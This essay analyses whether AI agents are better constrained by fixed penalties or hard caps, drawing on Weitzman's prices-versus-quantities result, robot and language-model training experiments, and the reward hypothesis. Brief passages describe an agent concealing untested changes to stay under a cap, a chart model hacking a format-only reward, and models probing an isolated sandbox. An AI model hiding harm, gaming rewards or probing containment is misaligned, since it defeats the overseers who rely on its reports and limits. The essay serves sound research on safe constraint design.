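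A coding agent with an average budget across jobs behaves as it would under a penalty, like the delivery robot with one budget for all its buildings. If m is 3 and θ takes each of its two values in half the jobs, an agent that must average 2 untested changes makes 4 on slow days and none on fast ones, as it would under a weight of 8. The average budget and the penalty lead to different behavior only if a shock hits all the jobs together. If every job becomes slow to test, the agent can't make up for extra untested changes in one job by making fewer in another. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* makes the same point about permits, where perfectly correlated cost shocks change the permit price but not the quantities. So when the designer compares a penalty with an average budget, σ² in the formula should include only the shocks that jobs share.

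Even this difference disappears if the designer applies the budget only during training. The agent has learned to act as if each untested change carried a penalty of 8, and nothing adjusts that figure after release. The table assumes that half the training jobs were slow and half were fast, and that the agent keeps responding to θ as it learned to.

| Untested changes per job, with m = 3 | Half slow, half fast | All slow | All fast |
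|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty weight of 8 | 4 or 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Average budget of 2, used only in training | 4 or 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Average budget of 2, still enforced after release | 4 or 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Limit of 2 in every job, enforced at run time | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Only the last row is the cap in Weitzman's model. If all the training jobs had been alike, training wouldn't even determine how the agent responds to θ. The agent might have learned "make two untested changes" or "make untested changes while they gain more than 8", and it would behave the same under either rule until conditions changed.

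An agent can stay within its budget on average and still far exceed it in some episodes. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, tested simulated robots with a budget of 25 per episode. On one navigation task, robots trained with one standard method averaged 19 per episode, but the worst tenth of their episodes averaged 139. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that an optimal policy under an average budget can exceed that budget by any amount in a rare episode. Lowering the average budget doesn't reliably fix this, because in the paper's example, a budget low enough to prevent the excess also leaves the agent with no reward. When the limit must hold with certainty, the harm becomes predictable. In a small example from *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021), the best policy under such a limit did exactly 5 units of damage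 in every episode, while damage under an average limit varied widely.

Pooling causes a similar problem when users set a different budget for each job. Lamb and colleagues point out that an agent trained on the pooled total can exceed tight budgets and make up for it on generous ones, so two of their training methods learn a separate price for each budget. But none of their methods produced an agent that always stayed within its budget when the budget wasn't enforced.

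A real cap requires something outside the agent that stops it. For computing time or the number of steps, a program can simply count what the agent has used and cut it off. Gui's experiments used an isolated environment with no network access, which held even though the models probed it. Many harms are harder to stop in time, because the controller has to know what an action will do before the agent takes it. *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues, 2026) enforced comfortable room temperatures in simulated buildings by predicting the effect of each heating and cooling decision. The guarantee applied to the predicted temperature, so it was only as good as the prediction. The controller also needed a fallback for when no available action could meet the limit, such as while a cold building warmed up. The coding agent needs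 one too, since cutting it off halfway through a set of related changes might do more damage than letting it finish.

The designer should cap the total number of untested changes, rather than the number per job, if all the jobs touch the same database and the damage depends on the total. In that case, it doesn't matter which job an untested change occurs in.

### Harm that nobody measures

A penalty and a cap both act on what the designer can count. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) analyses rewards that leave out some of the things people care about. Under fairly general conditions, an agent that keeps optimising such a reward takes resources away from the omitted things and eventually makes people worse off. Neither a penalty nor a cap on untested changes addresses tests that the agent runs but has made meaningless.

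A cap can give the agent a stronger reason to hide harm. Under a penalty of 8, the agent gains 8 by concealing an untested change, whatever the job. Under a cap, it gains the shadow price, which rises with θ. Suppose m is 3 and concealing a change takes time and effort worth 15 to the agent. In ordinary jobs the shadow price of the cap is at most 10, so the agent conceals nothing under either rule. In a job where a flaw adds 20 to the reward, the penalised agent makes 22 untested changes, all of them in the log. The capped agent makes 15 and conceals 13 of them. The cap still leads to less harm in total, but the job looks normal to the designer.

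How a harm can be measured may decide the choice between a price and a limit before anyone compares the slopes. Weitzman mentions open-pit mines, where nobody can record how much pollutant seeps into the ground but an inspector can easily check whether the mine has installed the required equipment. A limit can sometimes be enforced with a yes-or-no check like this, without the running count that a price requires. Similarly, blocking all of an AI agent's access to a customer's medical records is easier than putting a number on the harm of each look at them.

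### What to watch

Since harm varies under a penalty and the shadow price varies under a cap, those are the figures for the designer to watch.

When m is 1, the designer expects a penalty of 6 to result in 4 untested changes per job, and a cap of 4 to result in a shadow price of 6.

| | Untested changes under the penalty | Shadow price under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| θ = +2 | 6 | 8 |
| As expected | 4 | 6 |
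| θ = −2 | 2 | 4 |

A designer who knows the slope of marginal reward can work out θ from either column. Under the penalty, the designer gets the warning after harm has been done, whereas under the cap the agent has missed out on reward instead. The shadow price also takes more work to obtain than the number of untested changes, which the designer already counts. To find it, the designer has to loosen the cap slightly in an isolated copy of the system and measure how much more reward the agent earns.

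A high shadow price has two possible explanations that call for opposite responses. If testing really has become slow, a shadow price of 8 against a marginal harm of 6 means the cap is too tight. If the agent has found a flaw in its reward, the same reading means the cap is working, and loosening it would be a mistake. The designer can't tell the two cases apart from the reward, so they need a separate measure of whether the work is any good. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that was trained to answer questions about charts, using a reward that checked only the format of its answers. The reward rose by a factor of 4.7, while accuracy rose by a factor of 1.1.

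When the Lagrangian method trains the agent, its penalty weight is a running estimate of the shadow price. Ramirez and colleagues note that a weight that never stops growing often means the agent can't meet the budget. Chen and colleagues saw the weight climb throughout training, from 1 to 50 in one run and to 61 in another, because the agent met the threshold only when the simulated building was almost empty. Late in those runs, violations kept falling in the training buildings but rose in the held-out tests, so designers need to check both the harm and the shadow price on jobs that the agent did not train on.

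## What training experiments show

Most experiments that compare fixed penalties with constraints train agents both ways in the same environment and check which agents meet a target. These experiments are good evidence that designers struggle to guess the right penalty weight. They are weaker evidence on Weitzman's question, because few of them change the environment after the designer has fixed the weight or the budget.

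### Simulated robots

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) reports an early comparison of fixed penalties with a cap. One task rewards a simulated robot for running in a wide circle but assigns a cost for leaving a safe zone narrower than the circle. The researchers trained a four-legged robot, the "ant", with penalty weights of 1, 5 and 50. With a weight of 1, the ants maximised their reward but incurred huge costs. With a weight of 5, they kept costs low but never learned to earn reward. A constrained method that recalculates the weight at every training step kept costs close to the limit and still earned reward. The researchers did not test a weight between 1 and 5, so one might have worked.

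Achiam and colleagues also trained the ant with the Lagrangian method. Costs stayed near the limit until about the 350th round of training, when the ant learned to run. The correct weight then rose faster than the method could adjust, and costs spiked. The correct weight therefore depends partly on the agent's skill, so a fixed weight that suits a clumsy agent may be too low for a skilled one.

Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019), in *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, trained another simulated four-legged robot to walk over rough ground using as little power as possible, with a minimum speed as the constraint. The penalised robots earned reward for speed up to the target and lost a fixed amount of reward for each unit of power they used. The table shows how far each robot's speed was from the target, in metres per second, and its power use in watts, which includes a penalty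 for knocking its legs against its body.

| Target speed | Weight of 0.001 | Weight of 0.0003 | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00, 159 W | +0.21, 324 W | 0.00, 142 W |
| 0.4 | −0.07, 385 W | +0.15, 467 W | +0.05, 253 W |
| 0.5 | −0.10, 366 W | +0.01, 594 W | +0.05, 361 W |

No single penalty weight worked at every target speed. With a weight of 0.0003, the robot matched a target of 0.5 metres per second almost exactly, but it walked at three times the target speed when the target was 0.1. With a weight of 0.003, it stood still whatever the target. The robot trained with a constraint stayed within 0.05 metres per second of every target in its training range. At 0.6, just outside that range, it fell slightly short and used more than twice as much power as at 0.5.

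However, the constrained robot also had the advantage of learning a different multiplier for each situation and target speed, while each penalised robot had a single weight. When Bohez and colleagues trained a separate robot for each target speed, the robots with the best of the four weights came about as close to the target as the constrained robots did, except at 0.5. The constrained robots still used less power at four of the five targets.

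### Twenty weights against twenty step sizes

Ramirez and colleagues ran a simpler test. They trained a classifier on 400 points, half of them in class 0, and required it to give class 0 an average probability of at least 70 percent. The classifier can only meet this target by misclassifying some points. They tried 20 penalty weights from 0 to 100, then used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for the Lagrangian method. The data, the model and the length of training stayed the same.

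| | Fixed weight | Lagrangian method |
|---|---|---|
| Runs within one point of the 70 percent target | 0 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Average probability in the closest run | 75 percent | 70 percent |
| Accuracy in that run | 74 percent | 84 percent |

The 14 smallest weights left the average probability between 50 and 54 percent, and the six largest raised it to 75 percent or more. The Lagrangian method missed the target only with the five smallest step sizes (one of them zero), because the multiplier rose too slowly to reach the right value before training ended.

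Some fixed weight might still work. In the successful runs the multiplier ended at about 1.83, and the sweep of fixed weights jumped from 1 to 2.15. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a finer sweep might well hit the target. The coarse sweep also explains the gap in accuracy, since the penalised classifier gave up accuracy to reach 75 percent when 70 would have been enough. The experiment does show that a step size is much easier to choose than a weight. Almost any reasonable step size leads to the right multiplier, while a designer who picks a weight has to guess the multiplier itself.

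Their second experiment measures how much computing time it takes to find a suitable penalty weight by trial and error. A small network had to recognise handwritten digits with at most half of its connections active. A weight of 0.001 left 84.5 percent of them active and a weight of 1 left 25.3 percent. After five more runs, each narrowing the range, a weight of 0.22 gave 50.5 percent, which was within their tolerance of one point. The search took seven runs of about eight minutes each, whereas earlier work had solved the same problem in a single constrained run. The constraint increased the time per run by 1.6 percent for the digits and 5.2 percent for the classifier. Such searches are also common in robot learning, where designers tune fixed weights by trial or by automated search before training, according to *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025).

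The search achieved very little in this case. The run with a weight of 1 had already met the limit, so a designer who only needed to stay under it could have stopped there. Accuracy on the training data was at least 99.96 percent in all seven runs.

Ramirez and colleagues also give arguments against their own position. A penalty suits a soft preference, or a rough measure with no clear threshold, because a hard limit would draw a sharper line than the problem justifies. Fixed penalties work with standard training software and are often good enough. Constrained training can oscillate or diverge, especially when it estimates the harm from small samples, and the remedies add settings to tune. A model that meets a constraint on its training data may also break it on new data. They reply that penalties are no better in this respect, which is fair, but a constraint in training still doesn't guarantee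 a cap in use, as experiments with language models confirm.

### Token budgets for language models

Reinforcement learning often makes language models write far more than necessary. Developers can penalize the model for each token (a word or part of a word) or cap the number it may use, so tokens take the place of harm in these experiments.

Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Batched Contextual Reinforcement*, gave a model three maths problems at a time and a shared budget of 5,120 tokens. They compared this with a penalty that grew with response length, up to a maximum of 1. The reward for solving all three problems was 2 in one penalised run and 5 in the other. Training was stable with the budget, but both penalised runs collapsed, with the model writing less and less until it got nothing right.

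They conclude that hard constraints are fundamentally better than penalties for controlling length, which is a broad conclusion to draw from two penalty weights. The collapse also looks more like a failure of training than a result of the penalty itself, because training didn't find the behaviour that scores best under the penalty. With a reward of 5 for accuracy, a model able to solve more than a fifth of the problems would score higher by using every token than by giving up.

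*LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used the Lagrangian method to hold a model to an average of 1,500 tokens per answer, in two runs that differed only in how the penalty worked. When the penalty applied to every token, answers shrank to almost nothing early in training. Length later recovered, and the model ended with 47.4 percent accuracy and 3,281 tokens per answer. When the penalty applied only to tokens above 1,500, training was stable and ended with 48.3 percent accuracy and 2,119 tokens per answer. The multiplier adapted in both runs, so adaptation alone didn't prevent the collapse in length.

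The way such models are trained may explain this. A common method samples several answers to a question, scores them, subtracts the average score from each score, and divides by the spread of the scores. Suppose it samples two wrong answers, one longer than the other. After rescaling, the shorter one scores +1 and the longer one −1, however small the penalty per token. So when answers are equally correct, even a tiny penalty pushes strongly towards brevity. If the penalty applies only beyond the token budget, two equally correct answers within the budget get the same score, and there is no such push.

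The same rescaling makes weights hard to interpret, because a weight that is fixed in the code may not act as a fixed price in training. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that when designers add the reward and several penalties together before rescaling, changing one weight also changes how strongly the reward and the other penalties affect training. They get steadier results by rescaling each part separately.

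Liu and colleagues also compared their method with an existing one that uses a fixed penalty coefficient. The starting model averaged 51.1 percent on four sets of maths problems, using 5,176 tokens per answer. Training with the fixed coefficient gave 47.2 percent with 3,277 tokens, and training with a budget of 2,000 gave 50.3 percent with 2,462 tokens. The budget was better on both measures, but the comparison covers only one setting of the coefficient.

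They then varied the budget and kept everything else the same.

| Average budget in training | Average tokens in tests | Accuracy in tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,643 | 47.1 percent |
| 1,500 | 2,119 | 48.3 percent |
| 1,750 | 2,410 | 49.1 percent |
| 2,000 | 2,462 | 50.3 percent |

Answer lengths settled close to each budget in training but exceeded it by 23 to 64 percent in tests, which used different problems and allowed much longer answers. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, the model used 1,556 on a fairly easy problem set and 3,976 on a hard competition set. Like the coding agent whose average budget applied only in training, the model behaves much as if it faced a fixed penalty per token.

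When computing costs money, a model should stop reasoning before its accuracy levels off, because the last few tokens add almost nothing to accuracy. Some arguments against fixed penalties on length ignore this cost. *Not All Tokens Matter* (2025), for example, proves that any such penalty makes a model stop before its accuracy levels off, and treats this as a defect. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026) makes a better argument, for a token budget shared between problems. Under that budget, the only downside of using an extra token on one problem is a lower chance of solving another that needed it. This loss is the budget's shadow price, which is zero when there are tokens to spare.

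### Safety scores and safety thresholds

Developers face the same choice when they train a model to be both helpful and harmless. They can subtract a weighted safety cost from the helpfulness score or cap the cost. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains robots controlled by vision and language models, argues against a fixed weight because training can still favour high-reward behaviour that exceeds the cost budget.

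*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) starts from a language model trained with a fixed weight of 2, then lets the weight adjust around a threshold. The weight rose while the model's safety cost was too high and fell once the cost was low enough, and 20 further training steps were enough. Looser thresholds made the model more helpful and less harmless, and the researchers chose a threshold of 1.495 because it balanced the two well. A threshold chosen this way is tuned just as a weight would be, so using a threshold saves effort only if the developer has some independent reason for the number.

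A fixed weight can also work if the charge begins at the threshold. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) penalises a language model only when its expected safety cost exceeds a threshold, and reports that a moderate fixed weight keeps safety high. A guarantee would require a much larger weight. For example, guaranteeing that the excess stays below 0.01 requires a weight at least 100 times the largest possible reward, so that no reward can outweigh the penalty for that excess. Like the charge in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, this penalty resembles Roberts and Spence's charge on pollution above the permitted amount. Both results suggest that the shape of a penalty can matter as much as whether its weight adapts.

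### Why small changes in weight can cause large swings

The ant's behaviour looks like the case in which Weitzman thought prices were most dangerous. A weight of 1 led to a huge amount of harm, and a weight of 5 to almost none. If marginal reward falls steadily as harm rises, and training finds the best policy for each weight, then marginal reward must lie between 1 and 5 over that whole range. It is therefore nearly flat, so a small error in the weight changes the harm enormously.

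A trade-off curve that sags, as in the cosine example, would produce the same swing. Perhaps an ant gains little by leaving the safe zone briefly and a lot by ignoring it altogether, in which case no penalty weight would make it leave briefly. Or training may have failed, since an ant that is penalized heavily for every mistake while it is still clumsy may never learn to run.

A researcher could check whether training failed by scoring the constrained ant's policy with a penalty weight of 5. If it scores higher than the penalised ant that earned nothing, training failed to find a better policy. If it doesn't, testing more weights between 1 and 5 would show whether costs jump or fall smoothly, as they would with a nearly flat marginal reward.

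The results from the walking robot are just as ambiguous. When Bohez and colleagues removed the limit on its reward for speed, a penalty weight of 0.003 made it stand still, while a weight of 0.001 let it reach the end of the course before time ran out. The digit network was less sensitive. A thousandfold change in the weight only changed the share of its connections that were active from 84.5 to 25.3 percent. Large swings therefore depend on the task, and a designer can't assume that every penalty will cause them.

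Experiments that vary a budget can measure the slope directly. In the table of token budgets, accuracy rises by 0.27 percentage points per 100 extra tokens from the first row to the second, and at the same rate from the second to the third. Marginal reward looks flat there, which would make a fixed price per token risky. Between the last two rows the gain jumps to 2.25 points per 100 tokens, which would mean that marginal reward rises. But those rows differ by only 52 tokens, so the jump may be noise.

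### Hitting the target is the wrong test

Weitzman compares the best price with the best quantity when the regulator chooses both with the same knowledge. Most of these experiments compare a guessed weight with a budget that is correct by definition, because it is also the target, and count any departure from it as a failure. This favours constraints, because harm *should* vary under a penalty when conditions change. If each unit of harm does the same damage, a delivery robot that causes 6 units of harm in a cramped building and 2 in a spacious one is behaving ideally, but it misses a target of 4 both times.

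Newer studies mostly use the same kind of measure. Belouadah and colleagues record how quickly an agent gets back within its limit, how much reward it keeps while doing so and how often it breaks the limit. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Physical-Risk-Aware Decentralized Agents for Constrained Vehicle Communications*, train vehicles to share radio channels, then vary the traffic density and the vehicles' movement to find where the limits stop holding. Judging whether a limit is still worthwhile in heavier traffic would also require a measure of the damage.

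### An experiment that would test the slope rule

The delivery robot could provide such a test. In the expected building, the most reward it can earn with h units of harm is 20h − h², so a weight of 12 and a budget of 4 lead to the same behaviour. The researcher would first confirm this by training robots with many different budgets and checking that the curve of maximum reward against harm is concave. The researcher would then move the robots to the cramped building (24h − h²) and the spacious one (16h − h²). The robots can keep learning there, but the weight and the budget stay fixed, and the budget must hold in each building separately.

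The researcher also needs to decide how much damage the harm does. The table uses three damage curves. In each, the marginal damage at 4 units is 12, so the same weight and the same budget are the best choices in advance. The robots also behave the same way in every row, so the researcher can train them once and score them three times. Net value is again reward minus damage.

| Total damage from h units of harm | Slope of marginal damage | Net value with a weight of 12 (cramped, spacious) | Net value with a budget of 4 (cramped, spacious) | Δ |
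|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12h | 0 | 36, 4 | 32, 0 | +4 |
| 4h + h² | 2 | 48, 16 | 48, 16 | 0 |
| 1.5h² | 3 | 54, 22 | 56, 24 | −2 |

The slope of marginal reward is 2, so the rule predicts a better result from the penalty in the first row and from the budget in the third. If real robots matched in the expected building but the advantage didn't change sign near a slope of 2, the rule would be a poor guide for them.

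The same runs can test what happens when the reward is wrong. If the researcher assumes that the true value of the robot's work is 20h − h² in every building, then the differences in reward between buildings are errors, and the budget should outperform the penalty by 4, 8 and 10 in the three rows.

Training results vary from run to run, so an advantage of 2 on an average net value of about 40 would be easy to miss. Doubling the difference between the buildings would make every Δ in the table four times as large. Increasing the difference much further wouldn't be useful, because once it is doubled, a robot with a weight of 12 would do no harm in the spacious building, and beyond that point the formula would no longer be exact.

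## Whether the result shows that a limit cannot be a weight

Weitzman's result means that no fixed penalty reproduces a cap in every environment. This does not by itself show that a utility function can't express a hard limit on an AI system. A utility function assigns one number to each outcome, and an agent that has one prefers the option with the highest expected number.

The argument is strongest when the agent is competent and the designer has made no mistake. A cap stays at the same level when circumstances change, but the harm an agent chooses under a fixed weight can vary, because the weight fixes only the exchange rate between harm and reward. The weight that holds the delivery robot to 4 units of harm ranges from 8 in the spacious building to 16 in the cramped one, so no single weight works for a designer who wants 4 units everywhere. If a utility function must have a constant exchange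 rate, it can't include this limit.

The arithmetic is right, and better training wouldn't change it. But it rules out only a constant charge per unit of harm, and a utility function can take many other forms.

### One objective and two messages

Weitzman's regulator has a single objective throughout, which is benefits minus costs. Without it, Δ would have no meaning.

The limit has no special value to this regulator. With costs as expected, 9 units of clean-up would be worth 198 instead of 200, so falling one unit short of the order is a small loss. Weitzman calls prices and quantities "messages" from the centre to the producer. They are instruments, which one party gives another to bring about a good outcome, whereas an objective ranks outcomes. If the regulator learned the plant's costs, the two instruments would become equivalent again, even though the regulator's values had not changed.

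Weitzman's *Optimal Rewards for Economic Regulation* (1978) puts both instruments into one formula. The regulator pays the plant

px − (w/2)(x − x̂)²

for x units of clean-up, where x̂ is the target, p is the price and w is the weight on missing the target. With w at zero this is a pure price, and as w grows without limit it becomes a quota. The table applies the formula to the first pollution case, with a price of 50 and a target of 10.

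| Weight on missing the target (w) | Clean-up if costs are high | Clean-up if costs are low | Average net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure price) | 6 | 14 | 216 |
| 1 | 7 | 13 | 218 |
| 7 | 8.8 | 11.2 | 211.5 |
| 97 | 9.88 | 10.12 | 201.4 |
| Unlimited (quota) | 10 | 10 | 200 |

The best weight here is 1, which is the slope of marginal benefit. Weitzman proves that the best weight equals this slope whenever the shocks are independent. He thought it highly unlikely that either extreme would be the best choice. In this formula a cap is a weight, but an unlimited one, applied to the squared distance from the target instead of to each unit of harm.

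### Penalties that imitate a cap

A designer could let the robot's penalty weight depend on the building. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) points out that weights which vary with context still form a single reward function, since the context can be part of the state. But the designer would have to work out the right weight for every building, including unforeseen ones, and a designer who could do that wouldn't need to choose between a penalty and a cap. Nor could the designer rely on the robot to report which building it is in, because a reward-maximizing robot would always report the spacious one, where the weight is lowest.

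A penalty that jumps at the limit requires much less knowledge. Suppose the robot loses 100 if it does more than 4 units of harm in a run and nothing otherwise. Exceeding the limit could gain it at most 64 in the cramped building, 36 in the expected one and 16 in the spacious one. It therefore does exactly 4 units in all three, under one fixed utility function.

The designer still needs an upper bound on what the robot could gain. If a flaw added 20 to the reward for each unit of harm, the robot in the expected building could gain 256 by exceeding the limit. A penalty of 100 would then no longer stop it, but a cap enforced from outside the robot would still hold.

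A penalty that jumps at the limit is a cap under another name. Anyone who objects to it on that ground concedes the main point, that a utility function can express a cap. The designer who sets this penalty also puts a weight on the probability of crossing the limit. If the robot can't control its harm exactly, its expected loss from the penalty is 100 times that probability, so it will accept a 1 percent chance of crossing the limit for any gain greater than 1.

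### An agent that shares the objective

An agent that knew the designer's whole objective and wanted to achieve it would need neither a penalty nor a cap. In the coding example where errors compound, it would make the ideal number of untested changes in every job.

A penalty or a limit can still help an agent that shares the objective but doesn't fully know it. For example, an agent that wants to avoid harm but can't tell how much damage an untested change does would benefit from being told "count each one as a loss of 8" or "make no more than two". Economists study such cases in the theory of teams, whose members want the same thing but each see only part of the situation. Weitzman's 1978 proof relies on that theory. He first works out how firms should respond to their own costs if they all shared the regulator's objective, then finds payments that lead self-interested firms to respond in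 the same way.

Payments can't always do this. Weitzman notes in a footnote that a firm should sometimes produce *more* when its own costs are high, for example because other firms' costs are higher still. Something similar can happen with a single plant. If marginal benefit in the first pollution case is 24 higher when costs are 12 higher, and 24 lower when they are 12 lower, the plant should clean up 13 units when clean-up is expensive and 7 when it is cheap. No payment based only on the amount of clean-up will make a profit-seeking plant do that. Weitzman's regulator would have to use "moral suasion or some other means". A plant that knew and shared the regulator's objective would do it without being prompted.

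### What the reward hypothesis requires

Weitzman's result leaves open whether a single number can express every goal an agent might have. In reinforcement learning, the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which is that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, prove exactly when this is true. They describe a goal as a preference between options, where each option gives a probability to every possible history of observations and actions. A reward that depends only on the latest step can represent the preference if and only if it meets five conditions:

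- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it still does when the same coin toss might replace either one with C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
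- Temporal γ-indifference: adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor, γ, that depends only on that step.

The first four conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who showed that these conditions guarantee a utility function over whole outcomes. The fifth lets the designer break that utility into rewards for individual steps.

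The robot's penalty of 100 meets the first four conditions because it is part of a utility function over whole runs. It fails the fifth if the reward can't depend on earlier harm. Suppose one way of finishing a run does 1 unit of harm and another does 3. Both are within the limit on their own, but after a first step that does 2 units, only the less harmful one keeps the total within it. No factor that depends on the first step alone can account for this change.

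The remedy is to include a running total of harm in the information the designer uses to compute the reward. Bowling and colleagues suggest a similar remedy for an agent that wants its total reward to vary as little as possible. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) describe related work on agents that aim to keep a total within a given range. They also argue that a reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and that rewards get their meaning from the preferences they communicate.

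### A cap on expected harm

A constrained Markov decision process usually limits *expected* harm, and here the theorems do rule out a single utility function. Bowling and colleagues give essentially this example, in which average harm must not exceed zero. A fast route earns a reward of 1 and does 1 unit of harm, while a careful route earns nothing and undoes 1 unit of harm.

| Option | Average reward | Average harm | Within the cap? |
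|---|---|---|---|
| A: toss a coin between the fast and careful routes | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |
| B: always take the fast route | 1 | 1 | No |
| A half the time, the careful route otherwise | 0.25 | −0.5 | Yes |
| B half the time, the careful route otherwise | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |

The robot prefers A to B because only A is within the cap. If the careful route has an even chance of replacing whichever one the robot chooses, both are within the cap and the robot prefers B, which violates independence. Continuity fails too. The robot prefers A to always taking the careful route, and always taking the careful route to B, but any gamble between A and B with some chance of B exceeds the cap, so no such gamble is exactly as good as the careful route.

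Adding a jump or a running total doesn't help, because every utility function satisfies independence. Bowling and colleagues conclude that constrained problems don't always fit their definition of a goal. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* treats constrained goals as real goals and as evidence against the reward hypothesis. Its example is an animal that gathers food while keeping its risk within what it can survive.

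A cap on expected harm is a strange thing to value for its own sake. It allows the robot to do harm when a coin lands heads because the robot would have been careful had it landed tails, even though the care it would have taken does not reduce the damage it did. If the designer cares about total harm over thousands of actual runs, a utility function can penalise that total directly. A cap on expected harm is easier to defend as a practical tool, since it is simple to state and methods for training with one already exist.

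Skalse and Abate, in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2023), reach a similar result in a different way. They require a reward to rank all policies correctly, including the bad ones. They prove that if some reward based on the current state and action can reproduce a ranking built from several rewards, then a fixed weighted sum of those rewards can too. No such sum can reproduce the ranking given by a cap on expected cost, except in trivial cases, such as when every policy already meets the cap.

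Skalse and Abate's standard is demanding because it concerns how a reward ranks all policies, not only which one comes first. In the expected building, a weight of 12 and a budget of 4 lead to the same best policy but rank the others differently. Under the penalty, 2 units of harm and 6 units both score 12, while the budget allows 2 and forbids 6. Skalse and Abate defend the standard on the grounds that training rarely finds the best policy, so it matters how the reward ranks the policies that training does find. They note that if only the best policy matters, then for any policy that doesn't randomise and depends only on the current state, some reward makes that policy the best. They also prove that such rewards can't express most kinds of risk aversion, or instructions such as "always be able to return to the start", but neither is a cap on expected cost.

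Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, look only at the best policies. They study goals that depend on how often an agent visits each state and takes each action there, including caps on expected cost. For some of these goals, no fixed reward has exactly the same best policies. The proof uses a goal that requires the agent to randomise, which no fixed reward requires. Their example is an agent that tries to spread its visits as evenly as possible. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows the same for a cap, using a two-state task where the best policy must randomise.

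Zahavy and colleagues avoid the problem by changing the reward during training, as the Lagrangian method does, and prove that the average of the resulting policies approaches the best one.

The impossibility results of Bowling, Skalse, Zahavy and their colleagues hold even in a single environment that the designer knows perfectly. Weitzman's difference between prices and quantities disappears under those conditions, so their results can't follow from his.

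### Limits with absolute priority

Some designers may want a limit that no reward could justify risking. A finite penalty doesn't provide this, because the agent will accept some chance of crossing the limit if the gain is large enough. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) states the stronger requirement as a condition called "Safety First", under which any option with some chance of an unsafe outcome, however small, is worse than every option with none.

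This condition violates continuity but can satisfy independence. It requires two numbers, which the agent compares in order. The agent first maximises the probability of staying safe, and uses expected reward only to break ties. In one example, the agent gives up a high reward on one path because the other is safer, and pursues the reward only when both paths are equally safe.

No single utility function can represent a limit of this kind, because the preference behind it is too strong. That would be true even if the agent knew everything the designer knew. A delivery robot with this preference would abandon all its deliveries to reduce the chance of a serious accident from two in a billion to one in a billion. Almost every action slightly changes the chance of such an accident, so reward would rarely affect what the robot did. A designer who finds that excessive is willing to accept some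 risk for some reward, and can express the limit with a large finite penalty.
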